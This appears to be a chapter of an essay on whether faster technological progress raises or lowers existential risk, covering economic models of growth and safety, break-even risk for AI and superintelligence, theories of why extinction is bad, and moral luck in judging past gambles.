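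Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall around 2049, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the figures to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is illustrative, not a forecast.

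Whether humanity can survive in this model depends on how fast the value of extra consumption declines. If each doubling of consumption adds at least as much wellbeing as the one before, the planner always values consumption too highly for the hazard to fall fast enough. If each doubling adds less, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so further consumption adds little and survival becomes possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that support the second assumption.

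The economist Charles Jones found a similar pattern in 2016. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), inventors in both Jones's model and Aschenbrenner's first version, from 2020, choose between ordinary and safety technology, and a society that grows rich enough turns to safety even though this slows its growth. Aschenbrenner warned in that first version that catastrophe might be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research yields less and less. Harris reports that Thorstad objected that technology, rather than consumption, probably drives the most worrying risks. In the later versions, the hazard depends directly on technology.

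There is a little evidence that people spend more on safety as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that hardly anybody 300 years ago had thought of humanity destroying itself, so nobody paid to prevent it. By 2020, on Ord's estimate, the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or about a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much higher, because it should include regulation and work on smaller disasters. The increase fits the model but is little evidence of whether spending will grow fast enough.

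### When protection falls behind

These results require all technologies, protective and dangerous, to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which they do not, and faster progress eliminates any chance of survival. In this example, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls with time t as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of how fast technology advances. The factor might represent the effect of growing trust between governments, if that trust takes decades to build and new technology cannot speed it up.

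If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the hazard falls as 1/(1 + t)^1.5. The total hazard over all future time is then 2, so humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the hazard still falls, but only as 1/√(1 + t). The total is then infinite, so catastrophe is certain.

Advanced AI might be a case of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has argued that extra researchers and computing power do more to help people build unsafe AI than safe AI. If so, slower growth would give safety research time to catch up. Speeding up only the protective work, which is the aim of differential technological development, would be better still.

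*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In this model, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard. Consumption doubles about every 35 years if it grows by 2% a year, and about every seven if it grows by 10%. Starting from no hazard, the faster-growing world would be five times as dangerous after 70 years. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, people use the new wealth to buy safety, so whether faster growth raises or lowers the risk depends on how people use that wealth.

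Carl Shulman objects to the 2020 version because no single planner decides how much the world spends on safety. A planner who chose for everyone would never have built nuclear arsenals, since nobody gains from a world with more of them. Governments built them because they feared conquest, and becoming richer doesn't remove that fear and may even pay for more weapons. Rivalry can also make new steps more dangerous, because a government or company that expects to lose a race has a reason to skip safety tests. This added danger moves the world towards the bottom row of the table above.

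One reply is that short-sightedness matters more than rivalry, because a government that ignores future generations leaves out far more people than one that ignores foreigners. Shulman answers that concern for future generations can make rivalry worse. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued that it should take the terrible risk of attacking first, because they cared about the distant future and wanted to save the world from lasting totalitarian rule.

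The planner in the model is quite impatient. At the simulation's 2% discount rate, the wellbeing of people a century from now counts for about 14% as much as that of people today. The hazard still eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard this as a strength of the argument, because it doesn't rely on unusual concern for posterity. But the policy that is "optimal" for this planner still leaves a 35% chance of catastrophe in the simulation. A more patient planner would start spending on safety sooner.

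The case where danger comes from haste shows most clearly how much the results depend on good policy. Without any policy, doubling the speed doubles cumulative risk (bottom row of the table). With a planner and the same values for safety and consumption as in the simulation, a brief doubling of speed would reduce the risk of passing through that stretch of technology by about a third. But the planner does this by cutting consumption by about 43% for as long as the faster progress lasts, and it is hard to imagine a real government doing that.

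Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model exaggerates how cheaply people can make several risky projects safe at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases protects against outbreaks from every laboratory in the area, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They also stress that they are not arguing against regulation. In their model, growth reduces risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They say slower technology is safer only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh this benefit. A model cannot establish whether policy fails to that extent, though the history of arms races gives some reason for concern.

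A commenter in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argues that speeding up may be a mistake if the world is still fairly safe and the coming peak of danger is very high, perhaps because of AI. If the hazard were 0.01% a year now and 1% a year for a century before humanity reached safety, the chance of surviving that century would be 37%. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would be half as long and the chance would be 61%. So if people are going to cross the peak anyway, they should cross it quickly. But if they could stay at today's level of risk, they could expect another 10,000 years, and many might prefer that to even a 61% chance of lasting much longer. The commenter would rather lower the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth.

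### The scientific and industrial revolutions

What these models imply about the past depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ord thinks that if farming had not begun when it did, it would probably have begun later, since people in at least five parts of the world took it up independently. The industrial revolution is a less clear case, because scholars disagree about whether it would ever have happened if it had not started as it did. The same question arises about the scientific revolution.

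If both revolutions would have happened a century later anyway, their early arrival probably made little difference to humanity's survival. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, starting early skips a century at the technology of about 1700. Humans posed almost no existential risk to themselves at that level, so skipping that century removes almost no risk. On Ord's formulas, humanity lost a century of pre-industrial life, when life expectancy was under 30, and gained a century at the final level if the date of its end doesn't depend on progress. Even if faster progress brings the end forward, the loss is small compared with a future that might last thousands of centuries.

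If the revolutions permanently raised the speed of progress, much more is at stake. Humanity may be spending less time with nuclear weapons before it finds a way to be safe from them, which would reduce state risk. But it may also have less time to test each new technology and build institutions that can control it. Sagan complained that power has grown faster than wisdom. If he is right, the speed-up was unbalanced and the reassuring result does not apply.

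Finally, the revolutions might never have happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning about stagnation is much weaker for the world of 1700 than for the present one. A society that stagnated in 1700 would eventually have died out, but mainly from natural causes. With a natural risk below one in 870,000 a year, it could have expected to last at least 870,000 years. A society that stagnates today, at the 0.1% annual risk in their simulation, can expect to last about 1,000 years. So one can consistently think that humanity would have lasted longer without the industrial revolution and that stopping now would be a mistake.

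## Weighing the benefits of technology against a chance of losing everything

Someone can believe that modern technology has shortened humanity's expected future and still think it was worth having, because people have gained so much from it. Whether they are right depends on how large the risk was. The *break-even risk* is the highest chance of catastrophe at which a technology's expected benefits still outweigh the expected loss.

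Suppose humanity's whole future is worth 100 without some technology, 110 if the technology works, and nothing if it kills everyone. If the chance that it kills everyone is *p*, the future with the technology is worth (1 − p) × 110 on average. That is more than 100 as long as p is below about 9%. In general,

break-even risk = 1 − (value of the future without the technology ÷ value of the future if the technology works).

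The break-even risk depends partly on the size of the benefits. If the technology made the future only 1% better, the break-even risk would be about 1%. It also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth diminishes, since doubling people's incomes does not make their lives twice as good. Finally, it depends on the value of the future that would be lost. The 9% figure holds only if the improvement lasts as long as humanity does. If the improvement lasts for one century, and humanity would otherwise have had a hundred, the technology adds only a tenth of a century's value to a hundred centuries, and the break-even risk falls to 0.1%.

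### What a year of science is worth

Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also help small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs these effects by comparing the world as it is with one where all science pauses for a year. Clancy estimates that the pause would eventually lower incomes by about 0.25% and average life expectancy by about 0.19 years. These losses would arrive about 74 years later, because discoveries take roughly 20 years to become inventions, and inventions take another 54 to reach a typical person. But the pause would also delay by a year the start of the period when small groups can make such viruses.

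Clancy introduces the model with a parent who can delay that period by a year. Without the delay, the child has an extra chance *d* of dying in an engineered pandemic. A child who dies will have no children either, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. The benefit of not delaying goes to the grandchild, whose life is about 0.13% better from higher income and 0.26% better from living longer. The benefit exceeds the loss as long as *d* is below about 0.19%, half of the combined 0.39%.

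The full model covers all later generations and gives a similar answer. In the version Clancy prefers, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and science is worthwhile as long as the new weapons add less than 0.13 percentage points to everyone's yearly chance of death. In a simpler version, where better health permanently raises population growth, the return is 331-fold and the break-even point is about 0.15 percentage points. An extra 0.15 percentage points a year is roughly equivalent to losing half of humanity every 320 years.

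Clancy calculates that forecasts from the 2022 existential risk tournament imply much less than that, about 0.002% a year for the superforecasters and 0.04% for the experts. Even the experts' figure lowers the return only from 69-fold to 48-fold. So faster science would clearly be good if engineered diseases could kill many people but never end civilisation.

The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The superforecasters' answers imply that engineered pandemics have about a 1 in 625,000 chance of causing extinction each year. The experts' answers imply a chance of about 1 in 4,375, roughly 140 times higher. Clancy measures the value of the future in years of the present world's wellbeing. On the superforecasters' figures, a year of science has a net benefit of about eleven days of that wellbeing. An extra year of danger reduces the expected value of the future by 1/625,000,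 which outweighs the benefit if the future is worth more than about 19,000 years.

| Whose forecasts | Yearly chance of extinction | Faster science is harmful if the future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1 in 625,000 | 19,000 years (simpler version: 91,000) |
| Experts | 1 in 4,375 | 95 years (simpler version: 472) |

In Thorstad's simplest model, the future is worth about 400 years if the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century for ever. Faster science is then worthwhile under the superforecasters' forecasts, but under the experts' forecasts it is not worthwhile in Clancy's preferred version. If the risk instead falls to 0.01% a century after two dangerous centuries, the future is worth about 640,000 years, and faster science is harmful under both sets of forecasts.

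These calculations assume that faster science starts the danger sooner without ending it sooner. If faster science also brings forward the vaccines and monitoring that make engineered diseases manageable, humanity doesn't spend an extra year in danger. Clancy thinks this is quite possible, since medical researchers moved quickly to work on AIDS and Covid-19. Biologists may also have already published everything an attacker needs, in which case stopping science would only delay the benefits.

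Clancy estimates a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One reason is that the third of participants most worried about AI also rated natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes, 14 times more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than the least worried third did. This suggests that some people are pessimistic about everything. Taking all these possibilities together, Clancy estimates a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

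Even a 6% chance that a year of science adds a 1 in 4,375 risk of extinction could outweigh the benefits. The expected added risk is about 1 in 70,000. That outweighs eleven days of wellbeing if the future is worth more than about 2,100 years of wellbeing, unless the chance that faster science reduces the risk cancels it out. Clancy acknowledges that heavy losses in a few scenarios could outweigh gains in all the others.

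### Why great wealth may not justify much risk

The benefits in Clancy's model are small because they come from a single year of science. Advanced AI might make people many times richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) finds that whether this would justify a far larger risk depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

Economists use a *risk-aversion parameter* to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If it is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before. Any value above 1 implies a ceiling on wellbeing, like the one that makes survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

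Jones fits the curve to the value that Americans place on their own lives, about $250,000 per year of life, or six times average yearly consumption. If the parameter is 2, a year of life is then worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year is worth 6 at today's level, 6.5 at twice that level, and never more than 7. The table applies Jones's curves to a simple case in which consumption jumps once and would otherwise not grow.

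| Consumption rises | Break-even risk, parameter 1 | Break-even risk, parameter 2 | Break-even risk, parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 1,000-fold | 54% | 14% | 8% |
| Without limit | 100% | 14% | 8% |

If the parameter is 1, enough wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing, and most people probably would too. If the parameter is 2 or 3, an already comfortable society gains little from more wealth, so even infinite wealth doesn't justify a one-in-six risk of death.

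In Jones's fuller model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and 10% a year with it, and all the risk comes when people adopt the technology. Impatience and ordinary mortality together reduce the weight of future years by 2% a year. If the parameter is 2, the future is worth 325 units without AI and 342 with it, so the break-even risk is 4.9%. Immediate infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350 and the break-even risk to 7.1%. With 10% growth, the break-even risk is 35% if the parameter is very close to 1 and 1.9% if it is 3.

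Small differences in the danger can matter just as much. In a simpler version of the model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. If the parameter is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, with either value of the parameter. Nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, so the model is a poor guide to the decision. It also leaves out growth from sources other than AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds this growth and finds that it weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

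*The Economics of p(doom)* reports much lower figures from a similar model. It assumes growth of 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without, and a discount rate of 3%. The break-even risk is 45% when the parameter is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5, and about 0.001% when it is 2. With a parameter of 1.5, people should accept an AI that is certain to cause their extinction only if the extinction is at least 196 years away.

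Most of the gap between Jones's 4.9% and this 0.001% comes from different assumptions about how well off people already are. In Jones's model, Americans today have six-sevenths of the highest possible wellbeing. The thresholds in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply that people already consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life is barely worth living. If the parameter is 2, they have 99.998% of the highest possible wellbeing, so AI can hardly improve their lives.

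That starting point also implies that people value a year of life at about 47,000 times their yearly consumption, whereas Americans' actual choices suggest about six times, so Jones's thresholds are more believable. But if the parameter is 2, Jones's curve implies that life is barely worth living at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and many people who live on less clearly value their lives.

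The ceiling on wellbeing makes past growth easier to justify than future growth. When most people were hungry and cold, extra income did them a great deal of good, so a larger risk could have been worth taking. Jones similarly argues that people in poor countries today have more reason than rich people to gamble on rapid growth.

Jones's results are much less cautious if AI also lengthens life. Ordinary deaths and extinction both add to each person's chance of dying, so a lower death rate can directly offset a higher risk of extinction. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, people would live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The break-even risk would then rise from 4.9% to 29% if the parameter is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if it is 3.

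### Bostrom's case for gambling on longer lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this exception much further. He compares creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it, whereas many people compare it to Russian roulette. He reasons that about 170,000 people die every day, and that without superintelligence everyone now alive will die within decades.

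The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the yearly death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%, and could then expect to live for about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%.

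The 1,400-year premise is speculative, because nobody has shown that ageing can be reversed, by AI or any other means. But even if the premise is much too optimistic, the result does not change greatly. The table shows the results of varying the formula's assumptions.

| What a successful launch brings | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | 97% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise no change | 77% |
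| 1,400 years, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| 60 years of life | 33% |
| A 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise no change | 25% |

The life expectancy of 1,400 years also depends on nothing else ending humanity. If other dangers kept the risk of extinction at 20% a century, life expectancy without ageing would be about 340 years, though the break-even risk would still be close to 90%. Discounting matters more, because someone who cares much less about distant years would place little value on living for many centuries.

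People could also wait until superintelligence is safer, which is a better choice than launching it now or never. Suppose that launching today has a 50% chance of killing everyone and safety research reduces this risk by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, they should wait a little over nine years, until the risk is about 19%. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die that year, most of whom would have lived if the launch had gone ahead. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years across a wide range of assumptions.

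The result depends on people continuing to die at today's rate while they wait. Bostrom says that if people expected ordinary medicine to reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence, because most of them could expect to still be alive.

Bostrom cautions that the calculation covers only people who already exist and does not by itself support any particular policy. He adds that nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into the military, or become permanent. He tentatively advises moving quickly towards the capability and then being prepared to pause briefly before using it fully.

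The gains and losses would also fall on different people. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left would gain from launching it at any risk below 67%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25%. People who are old, sick or poor therefore have more reason to want an early launch, and Bostrom argues that a policy that prioritizes the worst off should move faster. One could object that everyone has a claim to about seventy good years, after which further life matters much less. On that view, the young have the strongest claim, and society should wait longer. Bostrom replies that old age seems less valuable mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

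In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the argument reckless. Much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed the vast number of people who might live in the future, but the new paper leaves them out. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can reply that the calculation only shows where one moral view leads. The criticism is a little unfair, since the restriction is in the paper's subtitle, but Häggström is right that leaving out future people largely determines the result.

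Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life. Bostrom's model counts years of life and their quality, but many people also care about other things, including future generations. Some of the reluctance may come from doubt that people would really get the thousand years, since they accept operations with a 1% risk of death for much smaller gains. But patients choose that risk for themselves, and whether anyone may take such a risk on behalf of the whole world is a separate question.

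### Why extinction would be bad

Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and whether they are right depends on why extinction would be bad.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that a process that killed eight billion people would be terrible, but people disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards would also be bad.

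On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. They imply that nothing bad would happen if humanity ended because everyone freely decided not to have children, and the philosopher Jan Narveson concludes that people have no duty to keep the species going. The main argument for these views is that once humanity is gone, nobody is left to suffer from its absence. Torres holds an equivalence view but still thinks people should work hard to prevent extinction, because the deaths alone would be an almost unimaginable disaster. People who knew the end was coming might also suffer a despair that no ordinary disaster causes.

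*Further-loss views* also count the loss of everything that would have come later. The nineteenth-century utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong in one person's choice to remain childless, but he considered a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone rests on the same idea.

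If the loss consists of happy lives, it could be enormous. Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people might live over the next ten million years if the population stayed the same size and people lived 100 years. Some writers add simulated people on computers throughout the universe and arrive at 10^58 people, enough to outweigh any possible benefit to people alive today. *The Economics of p(doom)* mentions a well-known difficulty with adding up wellbeing in this way, which is that it can favour a huge population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are very good.

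Other further-loss views don't depend on counting people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is partly to want it to continue, so extinction would be bad because it would end music, friendship, jokes and everything else people value and do together. Others point to the projects extinction would leave unfinished, such as understanding the universe or achieving world peace. These losses are serious, but they don't grow in proportion to the number of people who might have lived, so someone who holds these views need not think a tiny risk of extinction outweighs everything else.

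A third group, which includes the philosopher David Benatar, thinks it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. But he rejects killing and thinks people should stop having children instead. Hardly anyone in this group would welcome a catastrophe that killed everyone, so even this group has reason to count the deaths as a harm.

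### The same gamble on two moral views

Bostrom's calculation uses the *person-affecting view*, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. The *impersonal view* also counts the good lives of future people who might otherwise never exist. Switching to the impersonal view changes the 97% figure greatly.

Suppose superintelligence would give each person alive today 1,360 extra years, as in Bostrom's example, but would do nothing for later generations. Suppose also that without it the population would stay at its present size for another T years on average. If only present people count, T is 40, the number of years they have left. The break-even risk is 1,360 ÷ (T + 1,360).

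| Whose lives count | Risk of extinction without superintelligence | T | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | Ignored | 40 years | 97% |
| Present and future people | 20% a century | 400 years | 77% |
| Present and future people | 1% a century | 10,000 years | 12% |
| Present and future people | 0.01% a century | 1 million years | 0.14% |

However, the impersonal view does not always favour caution. If a well-behaved superintelligence also reduced the other risks from 1% a century to 0.01%, humanity's expected future would grow from 10,000 years to about a million. Launching it would then be better than never building it, as long as the risk that the launch destroyed humanity was below about 99%.

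The impersonal and person-affecting views differ most sharply over delay. If other dangers amount to 1% a century, and waiting 50 years would reduce the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 19%, the wait would raise humanity's chance of getting through from 80% to 80.6%. On the impersonal view, this small improvement outweighs everything that people lose by waiting if the future is long enough. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make survival more likely. On the person-affecting view, the wait would be disastrous, because about 71% of the people alive today would die during those 50 years, and the average remaining life of everyone alive today would fall from about 1,120 years to about 350.

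The person-affecting view suits such a choice about the next few decades better than it suits choices made long ago. The industrial revolution changed which children were born, so practically nobody alive today would have existed without it. On a strict version of the view, the long lives of people today are therefore not a benefit of the industrial revolution, and their deaths in a catastrophe would not count against it. Anyone who defends the industrial revolution by pointing to how well people live now is counting people who would otherwise never have existed, and will find it hard to justify leaving out the people who would live after us if humanity survives.

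## Judging a choice by what was known or by how it turned out

Break-even calculations show whether a gamble is worth taking at given odds. But the people who built the first reactors and bombs did not have today's estimates of the risk, and nobody yet knows how their gambles will turn out. Anyone judging those choices first has to decide which facts should count.

### The doctor with three drugs

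Philosophers often discuss this problem using a case from Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). A doctor, Jill, can give her patient John one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve his illness without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

Suppose that B is in fact the cure. *Fact-relative rightness* depends on all the facts, including how the choice turns out, so by this standard Jill should prescribe B. *Evidence-relative rightness* depends on what the chooser knew or should have known. If a complete cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death 0, then Jill should prescribe A by this second standard, because A is worth 90 while B and C are each worth 50 on average.

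Jill should choose drug A even though she knows it is not the best. The philosopher Tanyi examines a compromise on which an act's chance of having the best consequences helps to make it right. That factor alone would favour B or C, which each have a 50% chance of being best, over A, which has none. Similarly, developing a dangerous technology might have a 90% chance of being the best choice and still be reckless, because it could have a 10% chance of killing everyone.

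The evidence-relative standard does not excuse every kind of ignorance. If a cheap blood test would have told Jill which drug was safe and she didn't bother with it, she should have known. The standard also does not make decisions easy. Some utilitarians judge acts by their expected value because nobody can know all the actual consequences, but the philosopher Fred Feldman argues that this does not make their theory any more practical. A complete calculation would require the value and probability of every possible outcome, which no inventor has ever had.

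Blame is a separate matter, because it also depends on motives and circumstances. If Jill prescribes A only because the manufacturer pays her to, she makes the right choice for a bad reason. If she prescribes B by mistake after two nights without sleep, she makes the wrong choice but may deserve little blame.

Regretting a choice is also different from judging it wrong. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, describes someone who declines to invest in a risky company and then watches its shareholders get rich. They may regret the decision and still think it was right, given what they knew. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* discusses a better-known example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls *agent-regret*, which a bystander would not feel, and people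 would think less of him if he didn't. A physicist who worked on the atomic bomb could feel agent-regret without having done anything wrong.

### Good and bad gambles, with good and bad endings

The chemist Thomas Midgley worked on two inventions for General Motors that later did harm all over the world. In 1921 he found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. Midgley got lead poisoning, and five workers at one refinery died in 1924, but the industry carried on. A few years later his team developed CFCs as a safer replacement for refrigerator gases that were poisonous or flammable. Nobody suspected until the 1970s that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. By the evidence-relative standard, the decision to sell leaded petrol was reckless, but the decision to sell CFCs was not.

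| | Ended well | Ended badly |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable on the evidence | The vaccination campaign that wiped out smallpox | CFCs in refrigerators |
| Reckless on the evidence | Routine flights by bombers carrying hydrogen bombs | Lead in petrol |

The bomber flights are the most debatable entry. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground, but neither exploded. Defenders of the flights could reply that airborne bombers were harder to destroy in a surprise attack and so helped to prevent one. Nuclear weapons as a whole and AI don't belong in either column yet.

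### How outcomes influence judgment

Most people find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated this in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although they had been told to judge only the thinking behind it. Across all such pairs of cases, they rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and higher after a failure 9% of the time.

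The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't. Another experiment avoided this problem by using bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or gamble on an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the bet affected their ratings even when he took the $200. They rated that decision at 15.1 if they learned that he would have lost the bet, and 9.3 if they learned that he would have won it.

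Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, though outcomes had affected their own ratings, and one was unsure.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original. But most participants thought outcomes *should* count. The average answer to that question was about 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only 44 people clearly disagreed. Those 44 also rated successes higher, though the group is too small to show how large the effect is. The experiments therefore show that outcomes change people's judgments, but not that everyone influenced by outcomes is violating their own standards.

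People can sometimes reasonably infer a bad decision from a bad outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be evidence of what the chooser knew, if the judge has no better source. Suppose half of all engineers are careful and cause a disaster 1% of the time, while the other half are careless and cause one 10% of the time. A disaster raises the chance that the engineer was careless from 50% to 91%, but a safe result raises the chance that the engineer was careful from 50% to only 52%. So a disaster is a good reason to hold an inquiry, whereas decades without nuclear war are very weak evidence that the people who built the arsenals were careful. If historians already know from the archives what those people knew, the outcome gives no further reason to praise or blame them.

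The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes experiments by Kneer and Machery which suggest that outcomes affect blame less when people can compare them. When people saw two cases that differed only in their outcome, they mostly blamed both agents equally. When they saw just one case, they blamed the agent more if it ended in harm, almost entirely because they assumed the agent had been more negligent. Anyone who judges the history of technology sees only one outcome, so they have to imagine others to make the comparison.

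### Gauguin's gamble

Some philosophers think that results matter morally. Immanuel Kant disagreed, holding that a good will that achieves nothing because of bad luck is worth as much as one that succeeds. *Moral luck* occurs if people can rightly judge someone by something partly outside that person's control.

Bernard Williams, who coined the term "moral luck", imagines a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin. The painter leaves his family in hardship and moves to a South Sea island, hoping to become a great artist. He can't know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams concludes that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself".

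Whether failure would make this Gauguin's choice unjustified depends on its cause. Lang (2018) explains in *Gauguin's lucky escape* that a shipwreck on the way would leave the choice neither justified nor unjustified, because the painter would never have tested his talent. If he reached the island and turned out to be mediocre, the failure would be his own and the choice would be unjustified. Williams accepts that even if Gauguin succeeded, his family could go on complaining.

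The obvious reply is that people should judge Gauguin by what he had reason to believe when he left. That includes whether anyone had seen promise in his work, whether moving to an island would help, and what was likely to happen to his family. If he had never painted before he left, his later masterpieces would have been luck and wouldn't show that he had chosen sensibly.

Lang considers six interpretations of Williams's argument and finds problems with all of them. If the value of the paintings justifies Gauguin, it shouldn't matter whether a shipwreck or a lack of talent keeps him from painting them. If he is justified because success leaves him without regret, then so is a bad painter who eventually decides that trying was worthwhile. And a man may stop regretting that he left his family because he has stopped caring about them.

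In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) makes a stronger case with examples from politics, where he argues that the result determines what the person has done. If the American Revolution had been a bloody failure that led to worse repression, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for their part in it. The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain agreed at Munich in 1938 to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had died of a heart attack soon afterwards, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but the agreement would not be the moral disaster that people remember.

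A revolutionary can say before the revolt begins that success will justify it and that failure will make them responsible for useless suffering, so judging the revolt by its outcome isn't just a change of mood after the event. Nagel makes an exception for acts so bad or so risky that no result could make them right, and risking everyone's life is an obvious candidate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to resist the argument. One is that people seldom know what others intended or how careful they were, so they use results as evidence, as in the example of the engineers. Susan Wolf suggests that a decent person accepts some extra responsibility for harm they have caused, even if they are no more to blame than someone luckier. Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how many things a person is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. If two people drive home drunk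 and one hits a pedestrian, that driver is responsible for a death as well as for drunk driving, but both drivers are equally blameworthy.

Zimmerman's distinction suits the history of technology well. If there is a nuclear war in 2060, the people who built the first arsenals will be partly responsible for a catastrophe, but they won't have been any more careless in the 1940s than if the war had never happened. Nagel would object that this doesn't fully remove luck from blame, because luck also affects which choices people face. A physicist who died in 1900 never had to decide whether to work on an atomic bomb. This objection makes it harder to blame anyone for anything, but it doesn't justify blaming the unlucky more.

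### Can a civilisation be in Gauguin's position?

A civilisation that develops dangerous technology in the hope of a long and rich future is a little like Gauguin, because it can't know beforehand whether it will succeed. Williams's two kinds of failure also have parallels here. If an asteroid destroyed humanity in 2100, people would never have found out whether they could live safely with their inventions, whereas destruction by an engineered virus would be their own failure.

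But Gauguin makes one decision and lives with the result, whereas a civilisation makes many, through people who often disagree and usually die before the results arrive. Most of those who bear the risk have no say in it, which puts them closer to the position of Gauguin's family, who may still complain after he succeeds. Gauguin can also point to a finished painting, but a civilisation's success has no obvious date, because even existential security would leave some chance of failure.

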